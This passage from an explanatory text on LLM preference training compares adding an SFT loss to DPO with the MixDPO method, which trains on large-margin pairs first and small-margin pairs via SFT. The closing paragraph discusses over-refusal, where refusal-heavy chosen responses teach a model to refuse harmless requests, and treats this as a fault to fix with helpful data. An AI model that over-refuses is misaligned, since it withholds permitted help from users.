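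The term helped most clearly in the refusal experiment, although filtering the data worked better there. In Shi and colleagues' runs, it had little effect on answer quality unless it noticeably changed the likelihood of the chosen responses. Meta didn't report the term's effect separately from the effect of masking the formatting tokens.

A related approach applies the SFT loss only where the preference loss seems least useful. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and performance fell as the gap narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, therefore runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps first, then SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

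MixDPO outperformed DPO on three AI-judged benchmarks, with especially large gains in AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. This suggests that close pairs can still be useful when training no longer pushes down a rejected response of nearly equal quality. But MixDPO replaces the preference loss on those pairs, so the result doesn't show what adding a chosen-likelihood term to every pair would do. For most of the competing methods, Pang and colleagues tested models that another group had trained and released, so differences in training could have contributed to the gains. Two responses with similar ratings can also differ greatly in wording, so the close pairs aren't necessarily the ones that the CHES score would flag.

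Neither approach corrects a bias in the chosen responses. The SFT loss teaches the model to write long answers if the chosen responses are mostly long, and it reinforces refusal if they are all refusals. Adding harmless prompts with helpful chosen answers addresses the cause of over-refusal more directly than any change to $\lambda$, $\beta$ or the learning rate.
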